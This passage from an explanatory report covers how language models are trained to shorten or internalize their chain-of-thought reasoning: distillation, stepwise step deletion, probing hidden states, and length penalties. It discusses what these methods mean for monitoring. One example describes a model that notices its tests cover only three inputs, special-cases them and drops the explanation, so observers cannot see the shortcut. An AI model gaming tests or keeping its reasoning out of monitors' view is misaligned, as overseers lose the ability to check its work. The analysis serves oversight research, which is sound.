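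None of the successful cases seems to need a long chain of dependent steps. Ignoring a misleading opinion is closer to a habit than a calculation. A judge's criteria do not depend on one another, so a network can weigh several in parallel within one forward pass. In the mathematics problems, however, each step uses the result of the one before, and distillation did not help. The distilled model scored about as badly as the original had without reasoning, and taking a majority vote over ten attempts got it only to 7.35%.

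Poor data may explain some of that failure. Yu and colleagues had 7,461 question-answer pairs for this task, and only 56.8% of the answers were correct. Too little training probably wasn't the problem, since they trained for 5,000 steps on this task and at most 600 on the others. They conclude only that these problems require a very different kind of reasoning, and don't establish when answer distillation works.

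### What has changed since

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a much better teacher, R1. They trained one student on R1's full text and another on its final answers alone, then tested both on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 29.0%, the answer-only student 34.0%, and the full-text student 37.6%. The answer-only student wrote 321 tokens per question, compared with 8,741 for the full-text student. It therefore achieved more than half of the full-text student's improvement with about one twenty-seventh of the text.

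At the $10 per million output tokens used earlier, the shorter responses would save $8.42 per hundred questions but lose 3.6 right answers, so they would be worthwhile only if a right answer was worth less than about $2.30. A model this small normally costs far less per token, though. At a hundredth of that price, the threshold drops to about two cents, and there is little reason to give up the reasoning.

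But a 321-token "answer" is long enough to include reasoning. After its monologue, R1 writes a tidy solution for the user, and DeepSeek had asked for the key steps when it prompted a model to prepare examples of such solutions. For the pencils, that would be closer to "12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, so 408" than to a bare 408. The student in this experiment lost the false starts and the rechecking but could still write out the working. The result is therefore better evidence for shorter reasoning than for reasoning inside the network, and it does little to change what we can conclude from Yu and colleagues' failure on grade-school mathematics. They mention that other researchers had removed the written steps gradually, which worked much better than removing them all at once but still did not match written reasoning.

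The student's starting point may matter as much as the teacher. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that have learned to reason at length can distill their own reasoning and then solve hard problems with little loss of quality, using only slightly more compute than a direct answer. That compute can still include some written steps. The paper also finds that ordinary models collapse when they have to rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating someone else's. Llama-2-70B-chat was an ordinary model by this standard, so the 2024 failure may be weaker evidence about today's models than about that one.

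Companies can also cut costs while keeping the reasoning readable. In *Program Distillation* (2026), models work on a task over many rounds (Claude Opus 5 used 645) and turn what they find into ordinary computer programs, which then run without calling a model. A company that wants to sort ten million emails could pay for the reasoning once and keep the result as code that its staff can inspect. This suits tasks with rules that a program can capture. Many of these are also the cheap, repetitive questions for which written reasoning is hardest to justify financially.

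### Students that see reasoning but need not write it

Some training methods show the student the teacher's reasoning without requiring it to write any when it answers. Hsieh and colleagues introduced one in 2023, in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. The student gets two separate exercises for each question. In one it has to give the answer, and in the other the teacher's explanation, and training minimizes a weighted sum:

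loss = loss on the answer + λ × loss on the explanation

The constant λ sets how much weight the explanation gets in training. After training, the developer asks only for the answer, so running the model takes no more compute than if it had been trained without the explanations. The students needed less labelled data than with ordinary training, and on some tests they outperformed models more than 500 times their size. So training on reasoning text can improve a student's direct answers even if it never writes out the reasoning in use. But the tests mostly required short inferences, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, which resemble the tasks where Yu and colleagues succeeded.

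Developers can also train one model to answer in both ways. Li and colleagues mixed examples that had R1's full reasoning with examples that had only its final answers, and added an instruction to each, either to think carefully or to answer directly. In one version they chose at random which questions kept the reasoning. In another, only hard questions did, meaning questions on which R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed. On GPQA Diamond the results were:

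| Training examples | Told to answer directly | Told to think |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 34.0% (321 tokens) | – |
| Full reasoning only | 36.3% (5,134 tokens) | 37.6% (8,741 tokens) |
| Random mix, 40% with reasoning | 31.8% (847 tokens) | 36.7% (9,155 tokens) |
| Reasoning for hard questions only | 34.5% (799 tokens) | 38.9% (7,562 tokens) |

Students trained on both reasoning and direct answers were not measurably better at answering directly than the student trained only on answers. They should have been better if training on reasoning also strengthened the network's unwritten reasoning. The best mixture was half a percentage point ahead, which is within the margin of error, and it wrote more than twice as much. Mixed training did let the user switch between thinking and direct modes, and it slightly improved results in the thinking mode.

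*π²* (2026) reports a more favourable result from training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on its own reasoning about a curated set of questions over long documents. At low reasoning effort, its average score rose from 37.95 to 42.35. At high effort it did not improve, apparently because its own reasoning contained nothing new to it in that mode. The model still writes some reasoning at low effort, so this is not a no-CoT result either, but it does suggest that training on reasoning can help a model that has less room to write, at least on the kind of question it was trained on.

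A cruder way to get both modes is to average the weights of a reasoning model and a direct one. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) treats the depth of reasoning as a continuous scale that developers can adjust by changing the proportions. Kim and colleagues found a more abrupt change in the mixtures they used as teachers. In one pair of models, giving the direct model a weight of 20% halved the length of the solutions, and at 40% the mixture almost completely stopped reasoning before it answered. The proportions control how much the mixture writes, but writing less does not make it reason more internally.

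### Reasoning text in pretraining data

Pretraining data contain a growing amount of model-written reasoning. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add synthetic text to the data for R1's base model, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also says that the mathematics and code in those data exposed the model to many reasoning traces. Other developers add such text on purpose, often in a later phase called mid-training.

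The effect on direct answers could be positive or negative. A page that gives 48, 360 and then 408 trains the model to take small steps, as trace distillation does. But each step also trains direct answering a little, since the model has to get from "12 × 34" to 48 within one pass. If the writer skips 48 and gives only 360 and 408, the model has to work out more between one token and the next. Textbooks and expert solutions often skip steps. To predict them well, a model must either know the results of the missing steps or calculate them internally, so training on terse reasoning should strengthen unwritten reasoning more than training on fully written steps does.

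OpenAI has found that better-pretrained models also reason better without a chain of thought, which suggests that pretraining matters here. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki cites this improvement as one reason the company can rely less on reading its models' reasoning, but he does not separate the effect of reasoning traces from the effects of larger networks and more data. The cleanest test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with the traces and one with only the final answers to the same problems, and compare how well they answer new questions without a chain of thought.

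### Thinking at length, training on the conclusions, thinking again

Yu and colleagues hoped that a model could repeat their procedure continually, making more and more tasks automatic and saving its slow reasoning for whatever it still could not do. The general scheme goes by the name of amplification and distillation. Write M_0 for the starting model and A(M) for the same model when it has time to reason at length. Each round then trains the model to give directly what it could previously reach only by reasoning:

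M_(k+1) = M_k after training on pairs of a question x and the conclusion A(M_k)(x)

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, learned in a similar way. It searched ahead through many continuations, trained its network to predict the moves the search selected, and then searched again with the improved network. The network eventually played strongly without search, though search still made it much stronger.

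Suppose a language model initially completes four steps of some kind of problem per pass, so a 1,200-step problem takes 300 tokens. If a round of training raises this to six steps per pass, the same problem takes 200 tokens, or the model can use 300 tokens to solve an 1,800-step problem. The next round starts from six steps per pass. But no round adds layers to the network, so the number of steps per pass has a ceiling, and the model will still need written reasoning for any sufficiently long calculation that is new to it.

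A model can get around this ceiling when the result of a long calculation is worth remembering. Once it knows a formula that took pages to derive, it can apply it in a single step, like a student who learned the formula from a book. The same goes for a useful intermediate result, a sense of which approach to try first, or a judgement that depends on many separate considerations. The loop should internalize all of these well. It should help little with one-off calculations, because knowing that 12 × 34 is 408 does not help with 57 × 83 unless the model has also learned the method.

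This matters for oversight because the conclusion a model is trained on can be a plan. A model that works out at length how to behave in some type of situation, and then trains on what it decided, may later behave that way without writing the plan down again. It would be following a plan it had already made in text, rather than planning silently. A developer could have read that text, but the procedure of Yu and colleagues discards it. Keeping and checking the reasoning behind every training example would therefore recover a good part of what a monitor can't see later.

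So far the measured gains from such a loop are modest. On grade-school mathematics, the first round did not improve Llama-2-70B-chat, so a second round had nothing to build on. With GPT-OSS-20B, one round raised the low-effort score but not the high-effort score. More rounds would presumably bring the two scores closer together, but the loop can keep improving the model only if the high-effort score rises too. That experiment also trained on full reasoning, whereas the scheme calls for training on conclusions alone. Errors can also accumulate, because if most of a model's attempts agree on a wrong answer, the filter keeps it and the next round starts from a model that has learned the mistake.

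DeepSeek's training of R1 shows that a developer can successfully train on model outputs over repeated rounds without removing the written reasoning. The company collected reasoning from an earlier model, R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite it to be more readable, trained on the result, and applied reinforcement learning. It then selected good outputs, trained on those, and applied reinforcement learning again. Because the training data included reasoning as well as conclusions, the model became more capable and continued to write at length.

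### Hidden reasoning as a defence against copying

A company that publishes its model's full reasoning gives competitors material for trace distillation. OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since o1-preview in September 2024. Pachocki writes that OpenAI did this mainly to keep the reasoning free of supervision, so that the company would never have a reason to train it to look good for users, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

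An unwanted side effect could be that competitors who see only the answers train their students on those alone, and the students learn to respond with little or no written reasoning. Li and colleagues show that such training can be worthwhile, since their answer-only student improved substantially and wrote very briefly.

In practice, competitors have had better options. R1 appeared four months after o1-preview and reasoned in long, readable text. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers say that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output. R1-Zero shows that a developer needs little of anyone else's reasoning. It was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format, and it developed long written reasoning by itself while its score on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.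 A rival that does collect OpenAI's answers could likewise use them as an answer key for reinforcement learning, which would also produce a model that writes out its reasoning.

Developers of small models have more to lose from hidden reasoning, because reinforcement learning works less well on small models than copying traces does. But they can use open models that show their full reasoning. Li and colleagues used R1 as their teacher, and *π²* used Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which is OpenAI's own. Hiding the reasoning seems to have led people to switch teachers much more than to distill from answers alone. That could change if open models fell far behind, since a hidden-reasoning model's answers might then be more useful for training than the full reasoning of the best open model.

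## Training a model to do without its written steps

Answer distillation removes a model's reasoning from the training data all at once, and it produced no gain on grade-school mathematics. Other methods use the written steps as guidance during training and then withdraw them, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer. Researchers call the result an implicit chain of thought because any remaining intermediate steps take place in the model's hidden states, the activations between its input and output.

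*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for internalization. For every possible input, the retrained model must give the same output it previously reached in many steps, and it must do so faster. Existing methods easily make the model faster, but matching the old output on every input is much harder, and most doubts about internalization concern this requirement.

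### Predicting a teacher's hidden states

Deng and colleagues introduced the first such method in 2023. They began with a teacher that they had trained to write out its steps. A teacher with L layers that writes T reasoning tokens leaves a grid of L × T vectors, one for each token at each layer. The method uses this grid in three stages:

1. The researchers take one vector per layer, moving along the grid's diagonal, so that the lowest layer's vector comes from the start of the reasoning and the highest layer's from the end. For 12 × 34, that means roughly from the 48 to the 360. A student with the same number of layers receives these vectors in place of its own activations just after the question, and learns to give the answer.
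2. Another network, the emulator, learns to predict the vectors from the question alone. Training minimizes Σ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖², where z_l is the teacher's vector for layer l and ẑ_l is the emulator's prediction. The emulator has to reach layer by layer, in one pass, what the teacher reached token by token.
3. The emulator's predictions replace the teacher's vectors in the student, and the two networks train together on questions and final answers.

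The choice of vectors strongly affected accuracy. On four-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small, vectors from the diagonal gave 100% accuracy on validation problems, while vectors taken only from the first reasoning token, before the teacher had worked anything out, gave 29.9%.

The complete system raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%. On the word problems of GSM8K it reached only 22%, compared with 17% for direct training and 44% with written steps. Unlike multiplication, word problems also allow the same step to be written in different ways. To add 30 books and 25 books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and an emulator that minimizes squared distance will predict the average of the vectors for the two versions, which matches neither calculation. The researchers therefore had the emulator choose a token at each layer and predict the matching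 vector.

Before the third stage, those tokens gave a view of the internal reasoning and resembled the teacher's written steps, but the system solved only 9.4% of the validation problems. Training the joined networks on final answers raised this to 21.9%, after which the tokens no longer made sense to a human reader. When the researchers froze the emulator during the third stage, accuracy reached only 13.0%, so most of the gain depended on letting the hidden steps differ from the teacher's. This is a small, early experiment, but it suggests that hidden reasoning that first imitates readable steps may stop resembling them once training rewards only the answer.

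### Deleting the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this machinery with a single network and a schedule. They call their method stepwise internalization. Write x for the question, z_1 to z_m for the reasoning tokens and y for the answer. The procedure is:

1. Train the model on the full reasoning and the answer, with the loss −log P(y, z_1, …, z_m | x).
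2. Delete reasoning tokens from the front while training continues. After t updates, the number deleted is s = Δ × t ÷ T, rounded down. T is the number of updates in one run through the data (an epoch), and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch. The loss becomes −log P(y, z_(s+1), …, z_m | x).
3. Add a small random number o to s, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−4o). It is zero 98% of the time. Otherwise the model trains on an example with more steps missing than the schedule requires so far.
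4. Whenever s increases, reset the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each weight.
5. Continue training after the last reasoning token has gone.

In the training text for 12 × 34, each digit is a token, and the numbers are written backwards (84 for 48, 063 for 360, 804 for 408) because carrying starts at the lowest digit.

| Stage | Question | Reasoning the model still writes | Answer |
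|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

At stage 2 the model no longer writes the 48 but still writes the 360, so it needs some equivalent of the 48 in its activations when it adds the two numbers. At stage 6 the model writes only the digits of the answer.

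Each deletion changes the task, so the loss jumps when a model trained with s tokens missing has to work without one more. The random offset softens the jump because the model has already trained on a few examples from the next stage. Resetting the optimizer helps because it sizes its updates using a running record of recent gradients, which still reflects the old task after a deletion.

Deng and colleagues tested these precautions on seven-digit multiplication by leaving them out one at a time. Each time, accuracy fell to zero during training and never fully recovered. Deleting 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 also prevented the model from learning the task. Even with the full method, accuracy briefly fell to zero before recovering, and one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed never learned the task.

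Deleting tokens from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than deleting them from the front. Deng and colleagues suspect that a network can spread an early step over all the positions of the question, but must fit a late step, which depends on earlier ones, into the few positions just before the answer.

### Results from 2024

The table gives the percentage of right answers. The 2023 method is the one with the emulator.

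| Task and model | Reasoning tokens | Direct training | 2023 method | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits, GPT-2 Small | 46 | 29 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 digits, GPT-2 Small | 74 | 1 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| 7 × 7 digits, GPT-2 Small | 148 | 0 | – | 95 | 100 |
| 9 × 9 digits, GPT-2 Small | 246 | 0 | – | 99 | 100 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | about 20 | 13 | 20 | 30 | 41 |
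| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | about 20 | 17 | 22 | 35 | 44 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | about 20 | 28 | – | 31 | 74 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | about 20 | 38 | – | 51 | 68 |

On nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, was almost as accurate without written steps as with them, and 11 times as fast. GPT-4, which the researchers prompted with five examples but did not train, got none of these problems right even with written steps. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B without written steps scored higher than the 44% GPT-4 got when answering directly.

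A network with 12 layers can replace 246 tokens of reasoning because most of that reasoning isn't serial. The 81 products of single digits in a nine-digit multiplication do not depend on one another, so the network can compute them in parallel, and it still gets one pass for each digit of the answer. In 2023 GPT-2 Small scored only 10% on five-digit problems, and Deng and colleagues suggested that 12 layers might be too few for the intermediate steps. Stepwise internalization later reached 95% with the same 12 layers, so the main limit had been the method. The earlier emulator compressed the reasoning into one vector per layer at a single position, whereas stepwise internalization lets the network use every position in the question.

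Results on word problems were weaker. Although the training data reduced the reasoning to bare equations about 20 tokens long, every model lost accuracy when it stopped writing them. Phi-3 gained three points over direct training, compared with the 46 it would have gained with written steps.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

These results come from small models on narrow tasks, and direct answering has since improved so much that the comparison with GPT-4 is only of historical interest. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Two copies of the same model act as teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and a chosen fraction of its own reasoning, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities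 for each token towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns to continue as if it had already done the part of the reasoning given to the teacher.

When the researchers hid all of the reasoning on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored about 92%, close to the 94% it scored with full reasoning, and used an eighth of the tokens. It still wrote almost 300 tokens, enough for a short solution. The original model in its non-reasoning mode wrote about 260 tokens and scored 86%. The training therefore raised the score by six points with roughly the same amount of text, which is useful, but this does not show that the model can solve these problems without writing.

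The researchers also tried graph colouring, in which a model must give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. When they hid all of the reasoning during training, Qwen3-4B wrote about 70 tokens and its accuracy fell to 12%, below the 29% it had scored in non-reasoning mode before training. When they hid between 30% and 70% of the reasoning, the student beat the teacher's score of 92% by four or five points and wrote one half to two thirds as much as the teacher. On harder graphs that need six colours, the best student scored 80% and 89% on two test sets, compared with 45% and 62% for the teacher.

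Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model cannot fully internalize graph colouring, but another of their results complicates this. When they trained Qwen3-4B in the ordinary way on questions and finished solutions, with the reasoning deleted, it coloured 88.7% of familiar graphs correctly in 68 tokens. It could evidently do the task with almost no text, perhaps partly because each colour it writes down helps to determine the next. But this ability carried over poorly to new problems. The model got only 11.4% and 26.2% right on the two harder sets, and on GSM8K it scored zero and kept producing text until it ran out of tokens.

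The reasoning that remained after partial masking seemed disconnected, as if it began in the middle. This would make monitoring harder, because the remaining text is genuine reasoning but may lack the opening, where a model typically interprets the task and chooses an approach.

Internalization may also help with tasks that need less calculation. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic reasoning about long documents. A control token in the prompt could switch the benefit of this training on or off. Explicit reasoning used 12.4 times as many output tokens as implicit reasoning. The paper's explanation is that the models had internalized either the reasoning or some computation learned from it, so it is unclear how closely the hidden process follows the text.

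### Whether the steps are still there

In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) looked for the hidden steps in the Mistral 7B model that had gone through stepwise internalization. (This is a different Yu from the one in the distillation study.) The test problems were chains of small sums, such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2 and so on, ending with a question about A. For each layer, Yu trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each intermediate value from the activations at the last token of the problem. If the probe for layer 20 can recover the value of C on new problems, C is present in some form at that layer.

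The values became readable in order, each slightly higher in the network than the one before, as one would expect if the model were doing the written calculation layer by layer. In longer problems each step appeared in a later layer, and with five steps the model reached its last layer before it got to the fourth. Its accuracy fell accordingly, from 78.2% with three steps to 31.9% with four and 4.8% with five.

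When Yu told Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training, to answer directly, it did much better, getting 65.2% right even at five steps. But the probes found little besides the first value and the answer. Yu suspects the model relied on experience to guess well. However, Yu probed only the last token, and Qwen may have computed the intermediate values at earlier ones.

Yu then changed how the problems looked. Listing the equations in reverse order cut Mistral's accuracy on three-step problems from 78.2% to 13.7%, and dividing every number by ten cut it to 10.0%. Qwen fell only from 99.8% to about 90% in both cases. So the model with the more orderly internal steps was also more brittle. Reversing the equations makes the problems harder for a network that reads from left to right, since it can't work out any value until it reaches the last line. But dividing by ten keeps the equations in order,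 and it lowered Mistral's accuracy even further.

Bai and colleagues' small multiplication network gives the clearest evidence of real internal steps, because they could trace where it stored and retrieved its partial products. They also found that a network can learn such steps without a written chain of thought. They trained the same two-layer design on the answers alone, with a second objective of predicting the running sum from the activations at each digit of the answer, and it got 99% of products right. Without the second objective, direct training left even a 12-layer network at about 1%. The objective apparently helps by making the network connect digits that are far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the network has to connect distant digits only because the numbers are written in a line. If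 the digit products are laid out on a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough.

The running-sum experiment is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that if developers can train a network to keep one quantity readable in its activations, they could in principle do the same for others they want to monitor. But they would have to know in advance which quantities matter, which is harder for planning than for multiplication.

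### Why internalized reasoning fails on unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues studied internalization on simple counters. A counter adds up a sequence of numbers one at a time, keeping only the remainder after dividing each new total by some n. If n is 7 and the total is 5, adding 4 gives 9, which becomes 2. The written chain of thought lists the total after every number. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of 15 to 25 numbers, with 30 random seeds per configuration, and counted a run as successful if it got more than 95% of final totals right.

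Training with written steps succeeded where direct training failed. Stepwise internalization often succeeded too, but mainly on inputs like those in training. When the researchers sampled the numbers differently, which tended to change the sum, the models that wrote their steps lost little or no accuracy, while the internalized models failed far more often. In the two runs the paper shows in detail, accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs fell further as training removed more tokens.

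A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A model that writes its steps adds only two numbers from 0 to 6 at a time, and it sees all 49 possible pairs in training. A network that answers at once could instead add all 25 numbers and take the remainder once. If the training numbers are random, their sum averages 75 and almost always lies between 45 and 105, so the network learns the right remainders for sums in that range. A sequence of mostly fives and sixes may add up to 135, for which the network has never learned a remainder. The researchers similarly hypothesize that the internalized network has to take a remainder over many inputs at once, and that its layers may not learn to do this robustly from typical sequences.

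Although this kind of solution is often called a shortcut, adding everything first is a correct way to do the problem, and it is faster for a network that works in parallel. The network makes errors because it learns one part of the method only for the cases it has seen. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in language models. As Tsilivis and colleagues summarize it, the models can fit specific patterns and then fail to generalize.

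Other results also suggest that these networks do not simply carry out the written steps one layer at a time. For a given number of weights, wide networks with few layers internalized the counters more often than narrow networks with many layers. Networks with 25 layers, one for each step of the longest sequences, did poorly, while some with a single layer succeeded. Yu's Mistral model, by contrast, seemed to work through its sums layer by layer. Both tasks are essentially chains of additions, so the form of hidden reasoning must depend on the network and its training as well as on the problem.

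It is also hard to predict which tasks a network will internalize. Counters with n = 11 and n = 13 were harder to internalize than those with n = 14, 15 and 16, although written steps worked equally well for all of them. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a network can find a remainder after division by 15 by finding the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 in parallel, but that 11 can't be split into smaller problems this way. This can't be the whole explanation, because 16 can't be split this way either.

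### A problem that is only learnable with the steps

Internalization can also produce a network that direct training would be very unlikely to find. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a problem called sparse parity. The input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at k particular positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner is not told which positions these are. Suppose they are 2, 5 and 7, and the bits there are 1, 0 and 1. The written steps give the parity of the first of these bits, of the first two and of all three, which are 1, 1 and 0.

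Learning from answers alone is hard because a nearly correct solution scores no better than a wrong one. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7, a network that uses only 2 and 5 is right half the time, no better than guessing. With 50 hidden positions among 100, there are about 10^29 possible sets, and the usual training methods get almost no signal about which sets are close to the correct one.

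The written steps break this search into small parts. In the first phase, the network learns from all the steps. In each later phase, the earlier steps are deleted and the network has to produce the next one directly from the input. It has already learned the positions that produced the previous step, so it only has to find one more. For a simplified one-layer transformer, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of examples and updates needed for the whole process grows only polynomially with d, and that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the final network gives the right answer for every possible input.

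This final network adds up the bits in the hidden positions and checks whether the total is odd, all in one layer. The written values 1, 1, 0 helped it find the right positions during training, but the final network does not compute them internally. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove a related result for a deeper network that does compute the steps internally. It combines the hidden bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, with one layer for each round. With 64 hidden bits, that takes six layers. A probe might therefore find the intermediate results in one internalized network and not in another, even though both solve the same problem and are always right.

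The theorem by Tsilivis and colleagues guarantees perfect accuracy on all inputs, but the networks in their experiments with counters did not achieve it. The researchers attribute this mainly to a simplification in the theorem, where the function that turns a total into "odd" or "even" is built into the network. In the experiments, the network has to learn the corresponding operation from examples. The proof therefore shows that removing steps can lead a network to the right positions, but it does not cover learning this operation, which seems to be what fails in practice.

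### Prospects for commercial use

Stepwise internalization is cheap on a small scale. Deng and colleagues ran each of their 2024 experiments on one H100 for at most 24 hours, or at most $48 at $2 an hour. But training takes longer as the reasoning gets longer. Deleting 246 tokens at eight per epoch takes 31 epochs, and at that rate 8,000 tokens would take 1,000. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) used the method on other algorithmic tasks and trained for 16 epochs after each deletion, so just getting from 128 reasoning tokens to 8 took 240 epochs. Huang and colleagues delete about half of the remaining steps at a time, which reduces 63 stages to six for 64 hidden bits but requires knowing exactly how the steps fit together.

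The format of the reasoning is probably a bigger obstacle than the price. Every solution in the multiplication data has the same layout, so deleting the first eight tokens always removes the same part of the calculation. A reasoning model's 8,000 tokens have no fixed layout. They include false starts and rechecking, and the same step may come early in one text and late in another. Tasks that do have a fixed layout tend to be ones that an ordinary program can do at almost no cost, such as multiplying nine-digit numbers. That leaves a fairly narrow range of tasks that are regular enough to internalize, too loosely defined to program, and common enough to justify training a model for each.

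Shopping search falls in that range, and companies there already use related methods. Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform, has a search model that turns a query directly into codes for products. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OneSearch-V2*, first had a large language model reason about queries and condense the result into keywords. They then ran their small search model twice on each training example, once with the keywords and once without, and trained it to give the same output both times. The trained model needs no extra tokens in use. When the model instead had to write the keywords itself before choosing products, the share of purchased items that appeared among its top ten results fell from 20.5% to 9.0%. In a live test the new version raised orders by 2.11%, but it also included other changes, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to internalization.

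Speed is the usual reason for such designs. At Taobao, a single search can require a model to judge hundreds of products, and Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TaoSR1*, say that generating reasoning for each one in real time would take too much computation. They trained their model to give its verdict before its reasoning, so that the search engine can use the verdict without waiting for the rest. A model that reasoned first had also been less accurate than one that did not reason at all, at 67.4% compared with 75.0%. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Thinking Broad, Acting Fast*, say they internalized the reasoning of a search model at Alibaba's international business because of latency. *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT* (2025) describes a similar system at the Chinese company Meituan, whose search makes hundreds of millions of such judgements a day.

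All of these are specialized models that make quick judgements, and none was trained by deleting its written steps a few at a time. No developer seems to have said publicly that it trained a general-purpose model that way. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers publish little about training. But the method's weaknesses would matter far more in a general-purpose model. A search engine that misjudges an unusual query loses a sale, whereas a general-purpose model meets unfamiliar inputs all the time, and if it fails on them without written steps, its users have no working to check.

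Training on a mixture of long and short reasoning looks more practical than gradually deleting steps. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a network can learn the counters without a deletion schedule, from a single set of examples with none, some or all of the steps missing and a hint about how long the answer should be. The same model can then answer immediately or write out its steps, and when it writes them it handles unfamiliar inputs better than a model trained by gradual deletion. The researchers note that ordinary text also mixes long and short reasoning.

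If that works at scale, general-purpose models could internalize some of their reasoning even if no developer tried to remove the written steps. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence for this, since its models kept their performance on a task after training even when the researchers removed their reasoning tokens. Internalization would also fit OpenAI's finding that models with better pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. A model that learned this way would still be able to write out its reasoning, and whether it did so on a given task would depend on what its developer rewarded and what its users would pay for.

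## Training a model to write shorter reasoning

The simplest way to make a model write less is to lower its training reward for every token it uses. Reinforcement learning makes attempts with high rewards more likely, and a length penalty changes the reward for each attempt to:

R = correct − λ × (tokens ÷ 1,000)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty per 1,000 tokens. With λ = 0.02, each 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.02, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least two percentage points.

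Suppose a model's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.02 per 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If it gets 70% of its answers right with 5,000 tokens, its average reward is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Adding a 3,000-token check raises its accuracy to 74% but lowers its average reward to 0.74 − 0.16 = 0.58, so training gradually removes the check. A 3,000-token derivation that raises accuracy from 40% to 70% has the same 0.06 penalty but adds 0.30 for accuracy, so it stays.

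A developer can derive λ from prices. At $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 tokens cost one cent, so λ = 0.02 suits a product in which a right answer is worth $0.50. If a right answer is worth $20, λ should be 0.0005. The penalty for the check is then only 0.0015, so the model keeps it.

In practice the penalty can be much stronger than you would expect from λ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares attempts at the same problem. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts are right, four with 5,000 tokens and four with 8,000. Their rewards are 0.90 and 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the short attempts score +1 and the long ones −1. Eight attempts of equal length, half right and half wrong, also score +1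 and −1. So on easy problems, saving 3,000 tokens can affect the weights about as much as getting the answer right does on hard ones.

### What the penalty removes

A length penalty removes the text that adds least to accuracy, which can include the text most useful to an observer. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it notices that the tests cover only three inputs. It might write 300 tokens noting this and deciding to handle only those three. The explanation lowers the reward by 0.006 without making the program more likely to pass. An attempt that produces the same program without the explanation gets a slightly higher reward, so the model learns to leave the explanation out. It still takes the shortcut, but an observer can now find it only by reading the program.

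The same applies to other text that rarely changes the score, such as how the model interpreted a request or why it rejected an alternative. A plan that the model cannot carry out without writing it down remains, as the derivation does. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, a length penalty reduces the propensity to write reasoning down much faster than it reduces the necessity of doing so. It also puts some pressure on necessity, because the penalty does not apply to steps that the network learns to carry out internally.

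### Budgets, short examples and terse drafts

Developers can also shorten reasoning by letting the user set a token budget. During training, the prompt states a budget or an effort level, and the reward falls if the model overshoots it. The savings can be large, as Fable 5.1's effort settings showed. This is the easiest of these methods to reverse, because the user can always ask for more reasoning. But the developer decides how much text each setting produces. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, Astra writes much shorter chains of thought at medium effort than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. A customer who upgrades and keeps the same setting therefore gets less text to check without having chosen it.

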